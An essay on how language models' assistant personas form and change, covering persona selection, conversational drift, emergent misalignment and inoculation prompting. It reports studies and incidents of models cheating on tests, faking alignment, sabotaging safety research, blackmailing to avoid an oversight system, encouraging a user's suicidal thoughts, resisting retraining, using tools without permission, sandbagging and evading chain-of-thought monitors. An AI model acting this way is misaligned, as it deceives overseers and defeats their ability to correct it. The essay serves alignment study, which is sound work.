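A network can reduce its loss a little by learning which words are common, but to do much better it has to learn what the text is about. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires a method of multiplication, and that continuing a story requires a model of the people in it. They gave an Anthropic model that had only gone through pretraining the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend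 her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needed some representation of what each of them wanted and knew.

A persona is the character whose behaviour a language model produces. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, some AI safety researchers distinguished the character from the model. They called the model a simulator and compared it to the laws of physics, which govern saints and murderers alike without sharing their aims. A model can likewise produce a scheming character, then stop producing him when the scene changes. A good enough predictor could simulate people with any goals, so we can't infer from its skill whose goals it will act on.

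To turn such a model into an assistant, developers give it a document that looks like a conversation between a person and a helpful AI, and have it write the AI's lines. An early version of this method placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Developers now also train the model on such conversations, rewarding the replies they prefer. According to Marks and colleagues, this training mostly refines the model's picture of one character, whom they call the Assistant.

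### How a language model differs from an emulation

An emulation would run the same update rule as one person's brain, whereas pretraining fits a network with quite different parts to the recorded output of millions of people, including liars, novelists and people who were angry when they wrote. An emulation project can choose a person with a good record and expect the scan to preserve that person's motives. A language model doesn't start with any particular person's motives, so developers have to find a trustworthy character among the many it can produce.

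The characters are still made from human material, and they sometimes talk as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own laptop. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the many humans in the training data, since a person in the Assistant's position might well have a blazer or a laptop. An emulation might also forget that it no longer had a body, but unlike a language model, it would have memories of having had one.

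### The optimists' argument

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that human values are easy to learn. They reasoned that these values cannot be very complicated, because almost everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years. They expected that an AI should learn them before it becomes capable of great harm, and would then want help to stay moral as it grew more powerful. Each generation of AIs could help control the next. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, and says he is much more pessimistic.

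Together with the persona account, this makes an argument with four premises:

1. Pretraining gives a model human concepts, including concepts of decent behaviour.
2. Further training can pick out a decent character from those the model can produce.
3. That character directs what the whole system does.
4. The character stays decent in situations unlike any in its training.

Few people now dispute the first premise. Carlsmith uses it to support the second by contrasting AI training with evolution. Evolution could not have made early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model already has a concept of honesty when developers start training it to be honest. Carlsmith grants that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, but thinks having the concept so early makes the concept more likely to shape the AI's motives.

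Some evidence comes from the activity inside the models' networks, which researchers can break down into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular idea. In work that Marks and colleagues cite, features for secrecy and sarcasm were active when the model processed text about secretive or sarcastic people. When researchers strengthened these features, the Assistant became secretive or sarcastic too. Another team found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before any assistant training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

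These findings suggest that developers select and adjust a character instead of building one from nothing. But current methods may be better at finding features left over from pretraining than at finding new ones, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. They also work at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in models that people can understand and trust.

Some of the characters a language model can play are not human, and some are villains. Researchers once wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, a private thought about keeping its secret goal hidden. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Its training seems unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave better, and that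 descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. Models may therefore have learned from decades of warnings about AI how a dangerous AI is supposed to act.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) thought that Belrose and Pope had confused whether an AI would work out what humans want with whether it would care. He had only ever doubted the second. Pope replied that their essay argued that human values are so easy to learn and to connect to decisions that an AI will be aligned before it can destroy civilisation.

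*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* challenges this reply by arguing that new methods of reasoning may replace the old ones as training makes a network more capable. An AI with almost any goal could score well if it understood that a high score served that goal, so nothing in training would ensure that the old values carried over. Children are a poor comparison because they are born predisposed to want things like cooperation. A reward that works on them might only teach an alien child to speak our language.

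Marks and colleagues offer a reason to expect more continuity. They think training is more likely to reuse what a model already has than to build an alternative from scratch, just as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. A model that can simulate many people pursuing many goals has most of what it needs to act as an assistant. This expectation seems reasonable while assistants mostly hold conversations, but it would be weaker for an AI trained at length to run hundreds of factories from sensor readings, since no human character has done that. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without a persona.

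Another weakness of the claim about order is that order may not matter much when a network has enough data to learn difficult things as well as easy ones. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 90,000 years to read that much.

### Whether the character is in charge

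Even people who find the persona account useful are unsure of the third premise. Marks and colleagues compare several possibilities. On one view, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has purposes of its own. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no purposes of its own.

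They found some evidence against the monster. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and filled in the rest of the file, much as a model would before assistant training. It did not write a poem or reveal any hidden aim.

But another experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant does not write. A user's message described a coin toss to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water, which it dislikes. The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the same model before assistant training usually gave each side about an even chance.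 The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or the network itself may have acquired preferences, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

A system could also deceive people even if none of its characters lies. In a hypothetical example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, Bob would be telling the truth as far as he knew, and both characters would pass a test of honesty. A decent Assistant character might therefore not be enough to prevent the system from deceiving people.

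The fourth premise has the least support. Soares imagines an AI that learns to reproduce the thinking of the mathematician John von Neumann perfectly. It might then use that thinking to notice that it is not human, that it runs at enormous speed, and that the people directing it want things it may not want. Von Neumann would have reasoned the same way in that position. The AI would have his habits of thought but different motives.

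The example assumes that the motives differ, which is the point in dispute. But even an entirely human character could cause trouble. Most people do not want to be switched off or have their values rewritten, and few stories feature a hero who is content with either. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest writing such characters and adding them to the training data. They also want examples of how to cooperate with many copies of oneself and live without lasting memories. In these respects a safe AI would have to be less like a human, so resembling people cannot be enough to make it safe.

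### Predicting people without being like them

Yudkowsky objects to the idea that a predictor resembles what it predicts. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a web page that lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's writer could pick 83 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,051, but a model that reaches 8,051 has to factor it to predict what follows. Factoring becomes practically impossible when the primes are much larger, though multiplying them is still easy.

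The same asymmetry can arise with ordinary people. Suppose someone makes up nonsense words and ends with "mongo". Another person can imitate him by making up any nonsense word, but a predictor has to anticipate "mongo" itself. A predictor that gives "mongo" a probability of one in 100,000 has a loss of 11.5 on the word, while one that predicts him well enough to give it 20% has a loss of 1.6. Training rewards this improvement, although no human could make such a prediction. Yudkowsky adds that an actress who knows exactly which mistakes a man will make can play him perfectly without being prone to those mistakes herself.

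He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human and different from it, so it would be surprising if models came to think as humans do. The examples show that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Several readers accepted this but rejected his conclusion about how models think. A task describes what training rewards, and a network could perform it imperfectly in many ways. Humans also face tasks that nobody can do perfectly. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that people are predictors in the same sense, since they predict what they will sense next, yet nobody infers from this that people have no character.

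The weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument is the inference that a network trained on a harder task will think in an alien way. For a network that is still far from perfect prediction, borrowing human ways of thinking may be the easiest way to improve. Models use some of the same features to represent the Assistant and characters in books, which gives this some support. But Yudkowsky's argument may become stronger as models improve, if the remaining gains come from predicting things that no human can.

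Models already make some mistakes that people would not. They have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 while solving much harder problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 once called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect, then apologised because it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare the model to a novelist whose character states that water boils at 50°C because the novelist believes it. The mistake comes from the novelist's ignorance, not the character's intentions. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it also makes the persona account harder to refute, because its supporters can attribute any strange behaviour to the model portraying its character badly.

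### From strange motives to catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares made the wider case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith restates it, current training produces AIs with a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn reward. Such an AI would most want a world that humans would find worthless. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so building one with anything like current methods leads to disaster.

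Carlsmith thinks the claim about alien drives may well be true, but finds the evidence mixed. Models that have deceived people or resisted shutdown have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or protecting a value that people had given them. He also complains that pessimists count strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. Soares replies that squirrels' failure to invent birth control is little evidence of what they would do if they were clever enough to invent it. Likewise, the good behaviour of an AI that has never had a realistic chance to take over is little evidence of what it would do if it had one.

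Carlsmith mainly objects to the assumption that an AI will have ambitions for the whole future and pursue them as far as it can. An AI may instead refuse to seize power because it rejects that kind of action, as an honest accountant rejects embezzlement without working out what the money would buy. Such a refusal can come from motives that are not very human, just as image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses even though they make mistakes that no person would make.

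This is the weakest step in the book's argument, because an AI could have strange motives without planning to remake the world. But developers are training models to carry out longer and longer projects, which may give them the kind of goals that Carlsmith wants to avoid. He also admits that an AI with some long-term goals might look for a harmful way to achieve them that its scruples don't rule out. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of alien minds that are smarter than people, and would want to end that reliance quickly.

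### Models that answer for particular people

Researchers have measured how well language models can substitute for people. The results are also relevant to HCH, which requires a machine that answers every question as one particular person would.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer a long social survey as that person. The people took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer about 81% of the time. The model matched their first answers about 69% of the time, or 85% as often as they matched themselves. A model given only a person's age, sex, race and politics reached 71% on this scale, so the interviews were not needed for much of this accuracy. The interview-based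 model was less accurate at predicting how people divided or risked money in economic games.

A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people who had already answered hundreds of questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation was about 0.2, so the twins' answers typically accounted for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variance in people's answers. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

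The two results are compatible because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 90 people out of 100 think stealing is wrong, a model that always gives this answer is right 90% of the time, but it cannot identify any of the ten who disagree. Language models seem to be much better at predicting what people tend to say than what a particular person will say. That is a serious limitation for HCH, whose designers want Hugh's judgment but would get something closer to an average.

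Models can also learn to predict behaviour in experiments. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described one called Centaur in *Nature*. They trained a version of Llama on over ten million choices that more than 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also did fairly well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task. But the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat back 256 digits, while people manage about seven. It had learned to match human choices without acquiring a human memory, much like Yudkowsky's actress.

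None of these tests measures what a model values. A model can predict the answers of generous and cruel people equally well, so a higher score shows only that it knows more about people. The studies therefore support the optimists' first premise but don't settle the others. Evidence about values has to come from what a model does when nobody has told it which person to imitate. The coin toss is a small example, and a better test would give the model a real opportunity to gain something by behaving badly.

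### Language models as alignment researchers

Salamon hoped that emulated researchers would make later AI safe. Carlsmith has a similar hope for language models that are capable enough to transform safety research and still safe enough to follow instructions. This plan requires no brain scans, and the AI's task is much less demanding than ruling the world well. He thinks that if models keep following instructions about as reliably as they do now, people could get a great deal of useful research from them.

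*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that the plan to use AI to solve alignment is circular. Solving alignment takes a large amount of the most difficult kind of human thinking. A system that could supply it quickly would be clever enough to be dangerous, so its makers would need to have solved alignment already. AIs too weak to be dangerous could prove theorems but would not understand what the theorems were for.

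One reader replied that the proof of a great theorem consists of smaller results, each easier than the whole, and that a narrow mathematical AI could safely supply many of them. Another noted that reviewing research usually takes less time than producing it. These are good replies for work that people can check, such as a proof or a program that either runs or fails. They help less when the hard part is deciding what to prove, or whether a definition of manipulation is right. A model could give a persuasive but mistaken answer to such questions, and its human colleagues might accept it.

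A language model may also have a stake in the results of alignment research. Marks and colleagues argue that because Claude dislikes answering harmful requests, one can predict that it would not want developers to retrain it to answer them. Much alignment research is about how to change what a model wants, so a model with firm values, even good ones, might be reluctant to make those methods work well. Human reviewers could look for this reluctance, but they may find it hard to tell whether a weak result came from a reluctant model or an honest one.

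## What further training and use do to a language model's human-like character

Pretraining gives a language model many human-like characters, and developers pick one of them to be the Assistant. That character can still change, because developers train the model further before releasing it, and each conversation afterwards gives the model new text to respond to.

### Training after pretraining

In fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on a small, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. The model still learns by imitation, but from a much narrower source, often another model. In reinforcement learning, developers reward results instead. They don't have to show the model how a person would do a task, and a strange method receives the same reward as a human one if it produces the same result.

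Suppose a model cheats on one programming task in 1,000 because some of the programmers it learned from cheated. A model that only imitated them would keep cheating at about that rate. Now suppose cheating always passes the tests, honest work passes half the time, and in each round developers train the model to reproduce its successful attempts. The odds of cheating double every round, so the model cheats about half the time after ten rounds and 99% of the time after 17. Hanson's lineages of uploads multiply in the same way, but here the competition is between habits within one model. Cheating would have no advantage if honest work always passed too, so the outcome depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

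Vinge and Hanson could only argue about what would happen to a human-derived mind. Researchers can now run the experiments on language models.

### Drift during a conversation

To measure drift, researchers need to know which character a model is playing at a given moment. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors for this purpose. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software starts from a plain description of a trait, such as flattery. It records the network's average activity when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector, a direction in the network's activity. Developers can measure how far the model moves in that direction, or push it back.

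Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to find the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. They had three open models play 275 roles and compared the models' average activity in those roles with their usual activity as the Assistant. They also had other AIs pose as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with programming or writing, but moved well away from it when users talked about emotional troubles or questioned them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

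This drift differs from the slow change that Vinge described. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position along the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A new conversation also starts from the same network, much as Shulman's resets start from the same saved state. Drift could still build up in agents that keep notes from one session to the next.

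Moving away from the Assistant makes harmful answers more likely. When Lu and colleagues gave models a role and then asked a harmful question, the rate of harmful answers correlated with the role's distance from the Assistant, at 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel at about the same distance.

Their countermeasure is to stop the model from moving too far. Let h be the activity in one layer of the network, v the assistant axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the lowest position they allow along it. The correction is

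h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, the correction adds 2 to activity that measures 3 along the axis and leaves activity that measures 8 unchanged. Applying it to several layers at once in two of the models cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous role, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. These prompts work so well that many harmful answers remain. A model that gave harmful answers to 80% of them would still do so for about 32%. Lu and colleagues picked the settings that scored best, so the method might do slightly worse on new prompts.

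### Models talking to each other

A model can go further from its usual behaviour when no human is in the conversation. For its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic connected two copies and told them they were free to do as they liked. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most were writing about cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit phrases, emoji or blank space. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation.

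Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though those tests gave it a task or a role. In one test it began by planning a criminal network and ended with lines about a gateless gate. Copies that could end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching this state.

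*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions a possible but unconfirmed explanation, that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other just did. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first.

Their own experiment shows that Claude Opus 4 is not a special case. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of one model debated, they ended with a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, their styles converged, but some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku passed on habits such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

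Most of these changes are harmless, and the measurements mainly concern style. The changes still matter for debate or a machine version of HCH, because a shared habit is one more reason copies of a model might agree on a wrong answer.

### How narrow training can corrupt a character

Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand bad examples of one kind can make it behave badly in other areas too. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

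Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong answers in eight other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Misalignment also appeared when the researchers showed the model no wrong answers and only rewarded it for producing them. A reward is a single number that carries very little information about how a bad adviser talks, so the model probably had most of that character already.

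Further evidence came from inside the network. The feature that best controlled the misbehaviour was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned models. Some models trained by reinforcement learning also wrote in their private reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

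A calculation shows why a few bad examples might have such broad effects. Suppose a model initially gives 99% probability to a decent character and 1% to a malicious one. The decent character writes insecure code 5% of the time, by mistake, and the malicious one does so 90% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 18, so after three answers the odds are about 59 to 1 in its favour. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it does favour whatever makes the examples more likely, and a malicious character also behaves badly in other ways.

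A brain emulation's character should be less vulnerable than a language model's to training on bad advice. A mechanic who spent a week writing bad advice on someone's orders would still have his own motives. A language model contains many characters, so training can replace one with another.

The effect is common, but it appears in only some of a model's answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice in the same subjects.

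Good training can also undo the damage quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became less common but stayed above their original level. The repair was easy partly because the researchers knew what was wrong. A developer who did not know might get some warning from the network's activity, since the feature for the toxic character became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the usual tests still detected no misalignment.

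### Whether the bad characters come from human writing

If a model's worst behaviour comes from villains that people wrote, it is as human in origin as its best. Vetter and colleagues looked for the source by searching a million web documents for passages that activated the features behind emergent misalignment. They found stories about villains, domination and the harmful use of power. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material did change their behaviour.

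Human writing can have this effect too, at least when it consists of answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most popular answers did too, to a lesser degree. The two studies' results may differ because a forum answer, unlike a story about a villain, takes the place of the Assistant's reply.

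The damage from popular answers is harder to explain by the model taking on a villainous character. Zhang and colleagues suggest that further training may also make a model partly forget its earlier safety training and fall back on patterns from pretraining. Some of their results fit this, since a misaligned model's scores on large sets of questions had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the model before any assistant training. That correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so most of the pattern must come from elsewhere, including the new data.

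Most likely, human writing supplies the material for bad characters, and later training determines whether the Assistant becomes one of them. Removing villains from the pretraining data might therefore help, but it would not make careless fine-tuning safe. It could also weaken the model's understanding of how bad people behave, which it needs to recognise them.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

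Developers can avoid training a model on bad advice, but accidentally rewarding it for cheating is much harder to avoid. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Jose and Stastny gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests and told it about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. Models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time by the end of training. They then put these models in invented situations. In one, the model worked for a trading firm and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. In another, it could use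 blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would detect misaligned AI. The cheating models behaved worse than models trained on the same problems without the loopholes.

The best-known countermeasure, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The calculation about the two characters may explain this. If the instructions ask for insecure code, a decent character will write it as readily as a malicious one, so the examples no longer favour the malicious character.

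The cheating itself can also stop when the permission is removed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated on nearly every task when the training instructions included a sentence pointing to the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the method also reduces flattery and toxic language, and that it tends to work best with instructions that are good at producing the unwanted behaviour.

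The method does not always work. Jose and Stastny note that a similar 2026 experiment by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. An inoculated model may also misbehave when something in a prompt resembles the permission it was given in training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study of a variant intended to leave fewer of these "surprising backdoors".

How far misbehaviour spreads also varies with the training tasks. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it was more deceptive than before and more inclined to undermine oversight.

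Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to find out whether developers could inoculate a model in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 AI-written documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model seemed to accept this view, since it praised cheating, defended its position in debate and approved of its own cheating when asked to judge it. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without this preparation. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the unprepared models.

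The documents did work when they taught the model something new. When Jose and Stastny used them to link cheating to particular ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. Their explanation is that such training can add an association but struggles to replace an old one, such as the association between cheating and being a bad character. This is a problem for Marks and colleagues' suggestion that developers write stories about a new kind of AI, since those stories would compete with decades of older ones. The results also show that a model's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to how it will respond to further training. Jose and Stastny tested one model of moderate size, so a larger model or a larger set of documents might give a different result.

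### What rewards and markets select

Selection also happens between models. Developers train many versions, compare their scores and release the ones that customers will pay for. Customers want agents to be persistent, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't much use.

Persistence had a drawback in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose October release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026), a Hungarian news article, traces the problem partly to an improvement designed to make the model work more independently and keep going when something blocked its way. In tests it sometimes went too far, for example by trying to use a tool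 without permission. According to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for how it told users about its work.

This looks like the selection that Vinge and Hanson expected, in which the qualities that make a system succeed weaken its restraint. But OpenAI also selected against the resulting system by refusing to release it, at some commercial cost. That is reassuring only to the extent that other companies would do the same. Origo adds that OpenAI may train later models from the underlying model, and these could inherit some of its tendencies.

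In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account of a July incident in which OpenAI agents attacked another company during a test. The account describes what the agents did but does not show which stage of training was at fault, so we cannot tell from it whether rewards had selected for this behaviour.

There is also evidence that models can become better behaved as they become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release that September, reports that Astra respected limits on its authority better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own work, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the way it graded answers in reinforcement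 learning. These results are evidence against the idea that more training must erode a good character, though the figures are OpenAI's own, and Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers check it for signs of bad intentions. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It was able to do badly on purpose without being caught when testers told it to, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade the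 monitors.

Lower monitorability makes the good results less certain. If the monitors in the simulation relied partly on the chain of thought, flags may have fallen partly because the monitors missed more. Lower monitorability also makes it harder for a developer to select for good character. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are deceptive, and its tests wrongly reject a tenth of the honest ones. If the tests catch 80 of the deceptive models, about 2.4% of the models that pass are deceptive. If the tests catch only 20, the share is 9%, close to the original 10%, and the deceptive models that remain are the ones best at hiding their deception.

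OpenAI seems to recognise the danger. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which describes a "substantial decrease", and someone who is "deeply worried" by the trend. The headline also mentions a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist.

Competition may make models' reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a more efficient design in which a network passes its work through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about rivals, who might copy the design and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that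 others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable. If every company followed such a standard, none would gain an advantage by giving up readable reasoning, but a company that did not adopt it could still benefit from the more efficient design.
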